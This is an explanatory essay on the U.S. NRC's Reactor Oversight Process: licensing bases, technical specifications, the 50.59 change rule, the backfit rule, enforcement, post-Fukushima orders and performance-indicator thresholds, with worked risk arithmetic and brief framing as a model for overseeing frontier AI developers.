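# The NRC's Reactor Oversight Process as continuing supervision under a license, and what it offers frontier AI oversight

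## What is left to supervise once a reactor has its license

The Reactor Oversight Process (ROP) is the program through which the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspects and assesses the country's operating nuclear power plants. Congress created the NRC in 1974 to license civilian reactors and regulate their safety, when it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. A company needs an operating license from the NRC to run a plant. As the licensee, it may operate the reactor for an initial forty years, within the limits of the license and the regulations, and the NRC keeps inspecting throughout. The agency can demand immediate action from a licensee, up to shutting the plant down, according to the NRC's *Reactor Oversight* (2000), a public guide from the year the ROP began.

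A reactor's license records a judgment about a particular plant, based on what was known when the license was issued. Much of what that judgment relied on later changes. Equipment ages. By 2000, half of the 103 American power reactors had run for more than twenty years, and a test that a pump passed in its first year is poor evidence about its condition in its twenty-fifth.

Operators also retire, and a company may sell the plant or find that its business has changed since it applied for the license. In the 1990s American states began to open their electricity markets to competition. GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1998), testimony from the auditors who work for Congress, cited this deregulation as a reason to think that finding and fixing problem plants had become more critical, presumably because a plant that must compete on price has a reason to put off maintenance. Practice can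 also drift from the license without anyone deciding that it should. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the Millstone plant in Connecticut, where refueling procedures did not match the operating license.

Some faults also appear only when a reactor is in use. Fermi 1, a sodium-cooled reactor about thirty miles from Detroit, received its construction permit even though the government's expert advisory committee had found too little information to conclude that it could run safely. According to Longstreth and colleagues, the plant went through several years of low-power testing. After it reached full power, a problem in the sodium circulation melted two of its 103 fuel assemblies, though no radiation escaped.

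The NRC changed after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. Detailed reviews of control rooms followed, many at plants that already held licenses, and the NRC's *Reactor oversight process basis document* (2024) credits them with substantial improvements in design. A presidential commission accused the agency of focusing on licensing at the expense of safety. The NRC shifted its main effort to plants already running and began stationing two resident inspectors at every site, with the plant as their permanent workplace.

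The licensee still has "the primary responsibility for ensuring the safety of the facility", as NRC staff wrote in *Recommendations for Reactor Oversight Process Improvements* (1999), the proposal from which the ROP grew. Inspectors check only a sample of the plant's design and operation, as intended, and they mostly test whether the licensee is finding and fixing its own problems.

### Putting a number on an accident

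A regulator that inspects only a sample has to know where to look and how much a given problem matters. To judge this, the NRC relies on probabilistic risk assessment, a model that estimates how often combinations of failures would lead to an accident. Its most important output is the core damage frequency, the estimated chance per year that the reactor's fuel suffers severe damage.

A small example with made-up figures gives the idea. Suppose that a plant loses its outside electricity supply once in twenty years, a frequency of 0.05 per year. Both backup diesel generators then fail to start one time in 500 (0.002). When that happens, one time in ten (0.1) the crew cannot restore power before the fuel overheats. The frequency of this one path to core damage is

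0.05 × 0.002 × 0.1 = 0.00001 per year,

or one chance in 100,000 each year. A full assessment adds up a great many such paths.

If the licensee neglects the diesels so that both fail one time in 50, the path becomes ten times as likely, at one chance in 10,000 per year, even though the license has not changed. Supervision exists to catch this kind of increase in risk.

The NRC uses the size of the increase in core damage frequency as its scale. The ROP gives each problem a color, from Green for very low significance through White and Yellow to Red. To set the upper boundaries for the numbers that plants report, NRC staff varied the relevant input in a set of plant models until core damage frequency rose by one in 100,000 per year. That rise became the line between White and Yellow, and a rise of one in 10,000 became the line between Yellow and Red. The neglected diesels would add nine in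 100,000 if they stayed that way all year, so they would be rated Yellow.

The figure is a stand-in for harm to people's health, the agency's ultimate concern, which core damage can lead to. The estimates are also only as good as the failure data behind them. Longstreth and colleagues note that Congress's auditors welcomed the NRC's adoption of risk models but warned against using them as the sole or primary basis for regulatory decisions. The ROP is partly in line with that warning, since some of its thresholds come from existing regulations where no risk model applies.

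### SALP and the Watch List

In the 1970s, before the NRC rated reactors by color, it gave them letter grades from A to C, and Three Mile Island was getting B's, according to Lochbaum (2016) in *Reactor Oversight Process*. The essay was written for the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an advocacy group that has long criticized the agency.

The NRC introduced the Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance, or SALP, after the accident. Every year or two, a board of regional managers, headquarters staff and the plant's senior resident inspector reviewed a draft report on each plant. The report covered broad areas of work, which in SALP's later years were operations, maintenance, engineering and plant support. The board scored each area by majority vote, giving a 1 for high performance, a 2 for satisfactory and a 3 for minimally acceptable. The head of the regional office could make changes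 before signing.

The NRC's Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance (SALP) had no failing score, although its objectives at its launch in 1980 included identifying unacceptable performance and achieving consistency between regions. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *OIG Review of NRC's Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance Program (SALP)* (1989) examined three regions and found that each had its own way of rating plants that had shut down for poor performance. The auditors blamed the missing grade, though they still thought the program valuable overall. Inconsistent scores did real damage because the scores affected utilities' financial ratings and, to varying extents, the prices that state commissions let them charge.

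They were also hard to dispute or defend. UCS's *Nuclear Power Safety Report Cards* argues that the areas were so broad and the periods so long that an assessor could pick a handful of examples to support whatever view of a plant he already held. Industry had a different complaint, and the NRC (1998) acknowledged a widely held perception that its staff judged plants against "a rising standard of excellence" instead of the regulations. The NRC staff's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) recalls SALP's reputation as "inconsistent, highly subjective, and lacking transparency".

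Alongside SALP, the NRC kept a Watch List of troubled plants, which senior managers drew up at meetings twice a year. Regional heads could veto the outcome. According to the NRC, a listed plant usually faced a shutdown of one to two years that could cost $250 million to $500 million. But Lochbaum notes that the Dresden plant in Illinois spent nearly eight of SALP's last ten years on the list, and he thought the system amounted to little more than observation. A utility could not have predicted from a listing what would happen next.

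By the mid-1990s the NRC had critics who found it too harsh and others who found it too lenient. In a 1994 consultant's survey described by Longstreth and colleagues, 41 percent of plant employees reported retribution from the NRC for not going along with its requests. Several utilities paid for the survey, so it deserves some discount. GAO, which had no such stake, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Nuclear Regulation* (1997), finding that the NRC had let long-standing safety problems persist at some plants. It gave two reasons: the NRC was confident that redundant design features kept plants inherently safe, and it relied heavily on operators' assurances that they would make changes. The first reason amounts to trusting that the original approval was still enough to keep a plant safe.

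Both complaints could be true. If nothing ties a given level of performance to a given response, an inspector can press one plant hard over a minor problem while the agency delays acting on a serious one at another.

### SECY-99-007 and the seven cornerstones

The first attempt at a replacement failed. In March 1998 NRC staff proposed to score each inspection finding and compare the total scores with thresholds. The commissioners, who head the agency, disliked the scoring, the prominence of enforcement and even the use of colors. Meanwhile the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, had drafted a rival scheme that used thresholds on objective measurements to define three bands of performance. In the first, the utility deals with its own problems; in the second, the regulator steps in; and in the third, performance is unacceptable. After a four-day public workshop that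 autumn, the staff worked out a single proposal, known by its file number, SECY-99-007, and sent it to the commissioners on January 8, 1999.

The bands came from industry, which may make some readers suspicious. The NRC staff checked the proposed indicators against plants that the agency had already judged poor, average or superior. The indicators generally distinguished poor plants from superior ones but did less well with average plants. Some of the poor plants had problems, in their design or in other areas, that no valid indicator covered. So the staff paired the indicators with a baseline inspection, a minimum that every plant receives regardless of performance. They also conceded that some judgment would still be needed, because plants are complicated and differ from one another.

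The NRC tested the process at thirteen reactors during 1999 and began using it at all plants on April 2, 2000. Its framework divides the agency's safety mission into three strategic performance areas, which together contain seven cornerstones.

| Strategic performance area | Cornerstone | What the NRC wants from the licensee |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | Initiating events | Few upsets, such as sudden shutdowns or loss of outside power, that could start an accident |
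| Reactor safety | Mitigating systems | Emergency cooling, backup power and similar systems that work when called on |
| Reactor safety | Barrier integrity | Sound fuel cladding, reactor cooling system and containment building |
| Reactor safety | Emergency preparedness | Plant staff who can carry out the emergency plan |
| Radiation safety | Public radiation safety | Releases from normal operation within federal limits |
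| Radiation safety | Occupational radiation safety | Workers' doses under control |
| Safeguards | Security (at first "physical protection") | Protection against sabotage and theft of nuclear material |

The four cornerstones under reactor safety follow the course of an accident. Something upsets the plant, the systems meant to deal with it fail, the barriers give way, and only the emergency plan remains. A weakness at any one point is therefore serious but not a disaster, so a single bad color does not by itself condemn a plant. Some weaknesses, such as poor human performance or a workforce afraid to report problems, could affect every cornerstone in the table. The NRC calls these cross-cutting areas.

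In 2026 the NRC staff recommended large cuts in inspection hours, but they also reviewed SECY-99-007 and concluded that the framework's three areas and seven cornerstones were still valid.

### One quarter, from data to response

Every three months, each licensee sends the NRC performance indicators, which the agency compares with fixed thresholds. One tracks unplanned scrams, or sudden reactor shutdowns, adjusted for the hours the reactor has run. In the second quarter of 2016, Unit 2 of the Salem plant in New Jersey had its fourth unplanned scram, and Lochbaum shows the indicator moving from Green to White. Under SALP, the NRC might not have assessed this change for a year or more.

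Inspectors have also been working during the same three months. Suppose they found diesels as neglected as those in the example above. The problem becomes a finding if it is more than minor and the licensee could reasonably have foreseen and corrected it. The NRC then puts the finding through the significance determination process. An initial screening marks the finding Green if it would not significantly raise the risk of an accident. Otherwise it gets a closer risk analysis, sometimes with the agency's risk specialists, and the licensee's staff can review the work before the NRC settles on a color. A White finding is meant to have the same safety significance as a White indicator, so the NRC can combine the two in one assessment.

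At the end of the quarter, the resident inspectors and the regional office combine the colors to find the plant's column in the Action Matrix, a five-column table. A plant with all Green results is in the first column and receives only the baseline inspection. Its staff log Green problems in the corrective action program, the licensee's own system for ranking and fixing faults, and the NRC ordinarily takes no formal enforcement action over them. One White, such as the one for Salem's scrams, puts a plant in the second column, where a supplemental inspection examines the cause and the licensee's response. Worse colors, or more of them, move a plant into later columns and involve more senior NRC managers. The most severe responses include orders and suspension of the license.

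The NRC posts the colors on its website with the supporting data and inspection reports. Twice a year the staff plan the coming inspections, and once a year they write a fuller assessment and discuss it with the licensee in public. Managers may depart from the matrix, but when the commissioners approved the process, they told the staff to keep departures few and document the reasons for each.

### Approval alone and supervision alone

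The American system combines this cycle with a license. Comparing it with two simpler arrangements helps show what the combination adds, whether for reactors or for the most capable AI models. Both arrangements are simplifications, and most real regulators mix them.

A regulator that relies on approval alone exercises its control mainly through one decision before operation or sale, when it can refuse an applicant who has not made the case for safety. After approval, it has no standing program for checking whether that case still holds.

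Under supervision alone, a regulator monitors a firm continuously and can order it to fix problems. The firm does not need approval before each product or activity, so the regulator may learn of a new hazard only after the firm has created it.

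## The license as the standard inspectors check against

A supervisor with no license to refer to must argue each case from scratch. If she thinks a backup generator is too unreliable, she has to persuade the firm that it is unsafe, and the firm may disagree. An NRC inspector usually only has to check whether the generator starts within a set number of seconds and carries a certain load, because the licensee has already agreed to both requirements in a binding document.

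The license itself is fairly short. Most of what binds a plant is in its licensing basis, which consists of the regulations, license conditions, safety analyses and written commitments that apply to that plant. Two reactors of the same design can have different licensing bases because their owners made different commitments or the NRC licensed them in different decades. But most of the paragraphs in 10 CFR 50.54 are conditions in every power reactor's operating license (Code of Federal Regulations, 2016).

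The final safety analysis report is the central document in the licensing basis. The licensee uses it to describe the plant and analyze the accidents the plant must be able to survive. The licensee has to keep the report up to date because inspectors would learn little from comparing the plant with an old description.

### Technical specifications and the shutdown clock

The technical specifications are the part of the license that operators use every day. They set limits on temperatures and pressures, list the tests that equipment must pass and how often, and state which safety equipment must be working for the reactor to run. The NRC calls this last kind of rule a limiting condition for operation. When a plant no longer meets one, its operators have a limited time to take the action the specifications require.

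Under the NRC's standard specifications for a common type of American reactor, a licensee whose plant has two diesel generators, as in the earlier example, ordinarily has 72 hours to restore one that is out of service. If both are out, it has two hours to restore one. If it misses either deadline, it must shut the reactor down within six hours and cool it within 36. Many plants have since obtained longer repair times for a single diesel.

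The shutdown requirement applies without any decision by the NRC. The agency does not have to prove that the plant is dangerous at the time, and the licensee cannot keep the reactor running while it disputes the point. If shutting down would add risk, the licensee can ask the NRC to hold off enforcing the limit for a short time, but it must justify the request.

The clock starts only when someone notices the fault. Operators typically start each diesel about once a month to test it, and a neglected engine may pass its test on Monday and fail on Thursday when the plant needs it. A resident inspector who checks the maintenance records as well as the test results might catch the neglect.

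### Which changes a licensee may make alone

Nuclear plants change constantly, and if every new part needed the NRC's approval, the agency would receive more applications than it could handle and licensees would put off improvements. If no changes needed approval, the license would soon no longer match the plant. Licensing AI developers would raise the same problem more acutely, because they revise their models far more often than a utility rebuilds its pumps.

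The NRC addresses this in 10 CFR 50.59, *Changes, tests, and experiments*. The wording below is the July 2026 text from the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of federal regulations. A licensee works through the rule in roughly this order.

The licensee first decides whether the proposal is a "change". A change modifies, adds to or removes something from the plant or its procedures in a way that affects a safety function, the way the plant performs that function, or the analysis showing that it will work. Ordinary maintenance falls outside the definition, which gives licensees an incentive to classify work as maintenance. When the industry was drafting guidance on the rule, the NRC rejected the idea that a licensee could connect new equipment to a safety-related electrical supply and treat the work as maintenance on that supply. The objection appears in a list of the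 agency's comments circulated by Pietrangelo, of the Nuclear Energy Institute.

If the proposal is a change, the licensee checks whether a more specific regulation governs it. If none does, the licensee checks whether the change would require altering the technical specifications. If it would, the licensee needs a license amendment, however safe the change may be. For example, a utility that wants 14 days instead of three to repair a diesel generator has to apply for an amendment.

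Everything else goes through eight criteria. The licensee needs an amendment if the change would:

1. make an accident already covered in the safety analysis more than minimally more frequent;
2. make a malfunction of equipment important to safety more than minimally more likely;
3. more than minimally worsen the consequences of such an accident;
4. more than minimally worsen the consequences of such a malfunction;
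5. create the possibility of a new type of accident;
6. create the possibility of a malfunction with a different result from any already analyzed;
7. exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material;
8. depart from the method of analysis used to show that the plant is safe.

One yes is enough.

Suppose a licensee wants to replace the governor that controls the speed of one diesel engine. The old governor is analog, and its maker no longer sells it. The replacement, from another company, is also analog, controls the speed just as well, and fails in the same ways and no more often. The technical specifications stay the same because the engine must still start in the same time and carry the same load. The answer to all eight questions is no. The licensee writes down its reasons, installs the governor, and includes a summary in a report it must send the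 NRC at least every 24 months. It keeps the record of the change until the license ends.

Now suppose that it wants digital governors on both diesels, running the same software. The new governors may be more reliable than the old ones, but the safety analysis assumed that if one diesel failed, the other would carry the load. A single software fault could stop both at once, leaving the plant with no backup power, a result the analysis did not cover. Unless the licensee can show that a shared fault is very unlikely, the sixth criterion applies and the licensee must get an amendment before installing the governors. The public can ask for a hearing on an amendment. Under hearing rules the NRC published in November 2026, contested amendments generally follow a 12-month schedule, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).

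The weakness is that the licensee judges its own proposal first. Inspectors review a sample of these evaluations, mostly after the fact. Under an earlier version of the test, licensees had to decide whether a change might increase the probability of an accident at all, and they applied it inconsistently. The NRC replaced that version in *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999), which introduced the allowance for minimal increases.

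It may soon change again. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. The NRC's proposal of July 2026, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would let a licensee answer the first two of the eight questions with a risk model. Return to the diesels, and suppose that a change raises the chance of both failing to start from 0.002 to 0.0021. With the earlier made-up figures, core damage frequency rises by

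0.05 × 0.0001 × 0.1 = 0.0000005 per year,

or one in two million. The NRC's existing guidance on risk-informed license changes treats anything below one in a million as very small. Under the proposal, a licensee could use such a figure to show that the increase was minimal, provided that the NRC had already accepted its model for another purpose and that the plant kept its safety margins and layers of defense. The other six criteria would remain, so the digital governors would probably still need an amendment.

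The proposed change to the eighth criterion goes further. At present, a licensee can change part of an existing method of analysis on its own only if the results are conservative or essentially the same, and it can adopt a new method only if the NRC has approved it for that use. Under the proposal, the NRC could approve a licensee's program for checking its models, and the licensee could then adopt new methods that passed the program's tests. The agency argues that the present rule discourages plants from using better tools, which is plausible for safety analyses written decades ago. But it chose the restrictive wording in 1999 to keep control of the conservative assumptions behind its licensing decisions. A more accurate model often shows that a plant has more margin than previously thought, and the licensee can then use up that margin, for example by running the plant at higher power.

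The timing adds to the concern. NRC staff must judge whether a licensee's checking program is any good, and Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the people the agency had lost were "the very senior, most experienced folks". FedScoop quoted him in an October 2026 report on a different rule, *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*. The NRC called that rule its first major change to reactor regulations since Executive Order 14300, which implies that the revision of 50.59 was still a proposal. The order's deadline for final rules is late November 2026, eighteen months after the signing, according to the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*.

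### From a letter to a revoked license

An inspector who finds that a plant does not conform to its licensing basis has found a violation. Inspectors can also document a licensee's failure to meet a standard it set for itself, but the NRC can enforce only legal requirements.

When the NRC does not know enough to say whether anything is wrong, it can use 10 CFR 50.54(f) to require a licensee to answer questions in writing and under oath. The answers help it decide whether to modify, suspend or revoke the license. In October 1996, after the mismatch between license and practice at Millstone, the NRC used this power to ask every reactor licensee how it knew that its plant matched its documented design. The agency must show that the possible safety significance of the issue justifies the burden of such a request, unless it is checking whether the plant complies with its existing licensing basis.

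The NRC can also fine a licensee. The Atomic Energy Act set the maximum at $100,000 per violation per day, and inflation adjustments have since more than tripled it. Even so, a fine is small compared with the cost of a long shutdown. Since 2000 the NRC has rarely fined a plant over an ordinary inspection finding, relying instead on the extra inspection that follows a bad color rating. It mostly reserves fines for deliberate violations, violations with serious actual consequences, and conduct that obstructs regulation. Such conduct includes filing false reports and failing to submit changes to the NRC when 50.59 requires it. Hiding a change also makes it harder for inspectors to find other problems.

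Orders are the NRC's strongest tool. An order can require a licensee to take specific action, add a condition to the license, or suspend or revoke the license. The licensee can ask for a hearing, but the order takes effect at once if safety requires it. In March 1987 the agency ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. The plant stayed closed for about two years.

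The NRC can revoke a license for a violation, but also on new information that would have led it to refuse the license in the first place. This second ground keeps the original decision open for as long as the plant runs, which approval alone would not do. Revocation does not always end operation, because Congress foresaw that the public might need the electricity. The NRC's *Part Index*, a list of its reactor regulations, includes a section on Commission orders to operate a plant after revocation.

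### The backfit rule

A license also protects its holder. The backfit rule, 10 CFR 50.109, limits the new requirements the NRC can impose on a plant it has already licensed. This gives utilities a legal basis for their complaint about a rising standard of excellence.

The July 2026 eCFR text of *Backfitting* defines a backfit to include changes to a plant's equipment or design, or to the procedures or organization needed to run it, when they result from a new regulation or a new staff interpretation of an old one. An official who starts reading an old rule more strictly may therefore be imposing a backfit, even if the rule's text hasn't changed.

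The NRC can ordinarily require a change to a licensed plant only after a documented analysis supports the conclusion that the change would substantially increase protection of the public or of national security, and that this increase would justify the cost, including the cost of the plant's downtime.

Suppose that a modification costs $20 million and lowers core damage frequency by one in 100,000 per year at a plant with twenty years left to run. If a severe accident would do $50 billion of harm, the expected benefit is

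0.00001 × 20 × $50 billion = $10 million,

and the modification fails. If the harm would be $150 billion, the benefit is $30 million and it passes. These figures are invented and leave out discounting, but the difficulty is real. The answer depends on the estimated harm from an accident that has almost never happened.

The NRC does not have to do the cost-benefit analysis under three exceptions. The first covers changes that bring a plant into compliance with existing requirements or the licensee's written commitments. The second covers changes necessary for "adequate protection" of the public, which the NRC must require. The third applies when the NRC redefines what level of protection counts as adequate. The agency has to document why an exception applies, though in an emergency it can act first and document afterward.

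UCS helped shape the law on adequate protection by challenging the rule's 1985 version. A federal appeals court struck that version down in 1987 because it could have let the NRC weigh costs when deciding what adequate protection required. The NRC rewrote the rule the next year, and the court upheld the new version in 1989. A licensee must reach adequate protection regardless of cost, but cost can still influence how it does so when there are several ways.

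In its guidance, the NRC defends the formal review on the grounds that it brings discipline and predictability and uses everyone's resources well. I think predictability is the strongest argument, since few investors would pay for a plant if the regulator could change the license terms at will.

 Changes can also create hazards of their own, and the analysis has to consider whether a backfit would make the plant harder to operate.

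The argument against the backfit rule is that knowledge improves after a plant gets its license, but the rule puts the burden of proof on the regulator. An old plant can therefore lawfully run below the standard a new one must meet. Britain, by contrast, has its operators reassess their plants against modern standards about every ten years. The American rule's exceptions soften it, but applying them takes much judgment because no regulation defines adequate protection in general terms.

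Even the compliance exception can be hard to use. In 2015 NRC staff told Exelon, which then owned the Byron and Braidwood plants in Illinois, that its analysis of certain safety valves did not comply with the regulations, although the agency had accepted that analysis years before. Exelon appealed, and in 2016 the NRC's top staff official sided with the company. The rule can be seen as having stopped the staff from changing their minds at a licensee's expense, or as having made an earlier approval very hard to correct.

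The backfit rule may soon change. In September 2026 the NRC proposed a second package of revisions under the executive order. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) lists among them an update to how the agency sets new or revised requirements for existing facilities, which the backfit rule governs.

### The orders after Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off almost all power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. American plants were licensed on the assumption that such a long and complete loss of power would not happen. Plants that were unprepared for one were not violating anything, so ordinary inspection against the license could not have corrected the problem.

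A year later, on March 12, 2012, the NRC issued three orders. The first required every plant to have strategies and equipment, such as portable pumps and generators, for keeping fuel cool after a disaster worse than the plant was designed to withstand. The second required reliable vents at 31 reactors with containments similar to those at Fukushima, so that operators could relieve dangerous pressure. The third required better instruments for measuring the water level in spent fuel pools.

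The commissioners justified the first two orders as necessary for adequate protection, so cost could not block them. They instead gave the order on pool instruments an administrative exemption from the backfit rule, which suggests that they can avoid the rule when they agree that something should be done.

On the same day, the NRC sent licensees a request under 50.54(f) that required them to recalculate the earthquake and flood hazards at their sites with current methods and check their existing defenses. The agency asked for this information first because it could not yet say which plants needed changes. At many sites, the recalculated hazards exceeded those assumed in the license.

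The backfit rule had more effect on the next proposal. NRC staff recommended adding filters to the vents to trap radioactive material that would otherwise escape when operators opened them. The staff estimated that the measurable costs would exceed the measurable benefits, and they relied on other arguments, such as the value of an extra layer of defense. In 2013 the commissioners ordered vents that would work during a severe accident but left filters for further study. They dropped the filter proposal in 2015.

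In 2019 the commissioners made the requirements for emergency strategies and pool instruments a permanent regulation. The staff's draft would also have required plants to protect the emergency equipment against the recalculated floods and earthquakes. The commissioners voted three to two to remove that requirement, because the majority preferred to deal with the new hazards plant by plant. Commissioner Jeff Baran voted against the change, objecting that licensees could keep preparing for hazards calculated decades earlier.

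## Performance indicators

A plant can stay within every limit in its license and still be getting worse, for example by having more unplanned shutdowns than it used to. The NRC uses 17 performance indicators to catch this kind of decline, and the licensee's own staff collect the data.

The thresholds below come from the NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024), in effect since January 1, 2025. Critical hours are hours when the reactor is sustaining a chain reaction.

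| Cornerstone | Indicator | Period | White | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiating events | Unplanned scrams per 7,000 critical hours | 4 quarters | over 3 | over 6 | over 25 |
| Initiating events | Unplanned scrams with complications | 4 quarters | over 1 | none | none |
| Initiating events | Unplanned power changes of more than 20 percent, per 7,000 critical hours | 4 quarters | over 6 | none | none |
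| Mitigating systems | Events that did or could disable a safety function | 4 quarters | over 5 or 6, by reactor type | none | none |
| Mitigating systems | Mitigating System Performance Index (five indicators, one per system) | 12 quarters | over 1 in a million | over 1 in 100,000 | over 1 in 10,000 |
| Barrier integrity | Radioactivity in the reactor coolant | Highest monthly value | over 50% of license limit | over 100% | none |
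| Barrier integrity | Leakage of reactor coolant | Highest monthly value | over 50% of license limit | over 100% | none |
| Emergency preparedness | Correct and timely decisions in drills and real events | 8 quarters | under 90% | under 70% | none |
| Emergency preparedness | Key emergency staff who took part in a drill or real event | 8 quarters | under 80% | under 60% | none |
| Emergency preparedness | Long losses of emergency facilities or equipment | 1 quarter | 1 or more | 3 or more | none |
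| Occupational radiation safety | Lapses in controlling workers' exposure | 4 quarters | over 2 | over 5 | none |
| Public radiation safety | Releases above set dose values | 4 quarters | over 1 | over 3 | none |
| Security | Performance of security equipment | withheld | withheld | withheld | withheld |

Licensees report within 21 days of the end of each quarter. The original deadline was 14 days, but companies in the 1999 trial said they needed longer to get the figures right. Reporting is voluntary, and the NRC's *Voluntary Submission of Performance Indicator Data* (2000) suggested that the overall regulatory burden could become lighter.

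The counting rules are in NEI 99-02, a guideline that the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) produces jointly with the NRC and publishes. Its eighth revision applies to data from January 1, 2025, according to the NRC's *Performance Indicator Guidance*. At the same time, the NRC replaced its indicator of warning siren reliability with the one on emergency facilities, because it expects local authorities to switch to a national electronic alert system.

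### What counts as a scram

The scram indicator is a rate:

unplanned scrams in the last four quarters × 7,000 ÷ critical hours in the same quarters.

A reactor with 4 scrams in 8,000 critical hours therefore scores

4 × 7,000 ÷ 8,000 = 3.5,

which is above 3.0 and so White. The 7,000 hours represent a year of operation at 80 percent of capacity. A reactor that ran all 8,760 hours of a year would score 2.4 with three scrams and 3.2 with four, so the fourth would turn it White. If it ran for only 4,000 hours, two scrams would be enough.

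Performance indicators are easy to calculate, but deciding what to count can be hard. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Regulatory Assessment Performance Indicator Guideline* (2013) explains that licensees can submit a question when its counting rules are unclear. NRC staff and industry representatives discuss the question at public meetings until they agree on an answer, and approved answers become part of the rules.

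The NRC's *Archived FAQs* contain many such disputes. In November 2003 a control rod dropped into the core of Salem's Unit 2 during low-power tests, and the operators then shut the reactor down by hand. The resident inspectors wanted to count this as a scram because the reactor had been critical or very close to it. The owner won the dispute by arguing that the chain reaction was already no longer self-sustaining. At Oconee in South Carolina, a software error made the reactor's power rise unexpectedly, and the control system shut the reactor down. This shutdown did not count as a scram either, because a scram has to be rapid and the control rods had moved at normal speed.

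Other answers were stricter. Plants that scrammed in the 2003 blackout had to count the scram, even though the electricity grid was at fault. Another plant had planned a manual scram at 25 percent power, but its operators acted at 28 percent because they feared an equipment failure, and the scram still counted after the fear proved unfounded.

### The Mitigating System Performance Index

Before 2006, indicators for safety systems measured the percentage of time that equipment was unavailable. The thresholds were the same for large groups of plants, although an hour without a diesel generator is much riskier at some plants than at others. The thresholds could also conflict with the repair times a plant's license allowed. In 1999 the NRC raised the White threshold for emergency power from 2.5 to 3.8 percent to allow for 14-day repairs, since 14 days is 3.8 percent of a year. The NRC returned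 the threshold to 2.5 percent in 2000 after looking at plants' past data.

The Mitigating System Performance Index replaced these indicators in April 2006. For each monitored system, it estimates how far recent performance has moved core damage frequency from a baseline. It is the sum of two terms:

index = risk weight × (unavailability − baseline) + risk weight × (unreliability − baseline).

Unavailability is the share of critical hours in which equipment was out of service for maintenance or testing. Unreliability is the estimated chance that the equipment fails when needed. The full calculation adds these terms over all monitored equipment in a system, using weights from the plant's own risk model.

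Return to the plant with two diesels, and suppose that one is out of service. Core damage then requires a loss of outside power (0.05 per year), a failure of the other diesel (say 0.02) and a failure to restore power in time (0.1). Multiplying these gives a risk weight of 0.0001 per year. Over twelve quarters the reactor runs for 24,000 hours, and the first diesel is out for 360 of them, or 1.5 percent, against a baseline of 1 percent. Its estimated chance of failure is 3 percent against a baseline of 2. If the other diesel performs at its baseline, the index is

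0.0001 × 0.005 + 0.0001 × 0.01 = 0.0000015,

or 1.5 in a million, which is White. Neither term would have crossed the threshold by itself.

The two terms can also offset each other. If the same diesel had been out of service for only 120 hours, the first term would have been negative and the total would have been Green, despite the failures. A separate limit guards against this by turning the indicator White when equipment fails far more often than expected, whatever the total.

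The index also leaves some problems to inspectors, including failures with a common cause and faults that routine tests cannot reveal. For example, a maintenance error that disables both diesel generators at once is mainly a matter for inspection.

### Where the thresholds came from

The NRC based the original White thresholds largely on the fleet's past record. NEI supplied the highest value each plant had recorded, and the staff generally looked for a round number that about 95 percent of plants had stayed within. They preferred this to a threshold based on the average and the spread, because a few very poor plants could have raised such a threshold and made it more lenient. But they used the average plus one standard deviation for unplanned power changes and disabled safety functions, with data from 1995 to 1997.

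The Yellow and Red thresholds for scrams came from the risk models described earlier. The Red threshold is high because most scrams are harmless. If about 25 scrams a year add one in 10,000 to core damage frequency, each carries a core damage risk of roughly four in a million. For coolant activity and leakage, the staff used the limits in the technical specifications. Those indicators have no Red level because a plant that exceeds the limits must soon shut down anyway.

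The drill threshold had a weaker basis. The staff had only inspection reports, so they counted the absence of a reported problem as a success. They estimated 51 failures in 1,410 opportunities, a success rate of about 96 percent. They took the square root of that percentage, 9.7, as the normal variation. They subtracted it from the average and rounded the result up to set the threshold at 90 percent.

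The NRC concedes that this may not be mathematically rigorous, and the error is large. The NRC expected a typical plant to have about 120 opportunities in two years. With a 96 percent success rate, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 1.8 percentage points, far less than 9.7. The plant would normally fail four or five times, but it would need 13 failures to turn White. The panel of NRC, state and industry experts that chose the threshold nevertheless considered it a high standard.

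### Green values, late values and managed counts

Because about 95 percent of plants could already meet the thresholds, most values were bound to be Green. The fleet has since improved, and indicators worse than Green were 86 percent rarer in 2015–2024 than in 2000–2014. According to the NRC, all those in the later period involved upsets in plant operation, which implies that no plant left Green for its drills, radiation controls or coolant leakage in those ten years. Good performance may explain much of this, but the drill calculation suggests that some thresholds are also too lenient to distinguish a declining plant from one that is doing well.

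The most informative indicators also have limited effect. In the early check against plants that the NRC had already rated, unplanned power changes and failures of safety functions matched the ratings most closely, and the agency regards both as early signs of trouble. But neither indicator can be rated worse than White, because the staff could not tie them directly to risk, so a plant with 20 unplanned power changes per 7,000 hours gets the same color as one with seven.

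Even a well-chosen indicator can react slowly. Suppose the diesel in the example has been out of service for its baseline 20 hours each quarter, and this rises to 60 hours. If nothing else changes, the index will not turn White until the seventh quarter, though a resident inspector could notice the extra repairs in the first quarter. The NRC also accepts that a few serious events will happen with little or no warning from any indicator.

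Licensees may also be tempted to improve their numbers without improving safety. The most worrying case involves manual scrams, which operators use to shut down a reactor when they see trouble coming. Some in the industry argued that counting them could make operators hesitate. The NRC tried a replacement indicator for six months, found that it would probably miss some scrams that the existing one caught, and kept the original. This did not show that operators never hesitate, but leaving manual scrams out would have given licensees credit for shutdowns that still disturbed the plant.

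An unplanned power change counts only if it begins less than 72 hours after the operators discover the problem. A licensee with a non-urgent fault therefore has a reason to wait until the fourth day. Waiting may be sensible if it allows time to plan, but the indicator does not show whether the licensee waited to plan or to keep the change from being counted.

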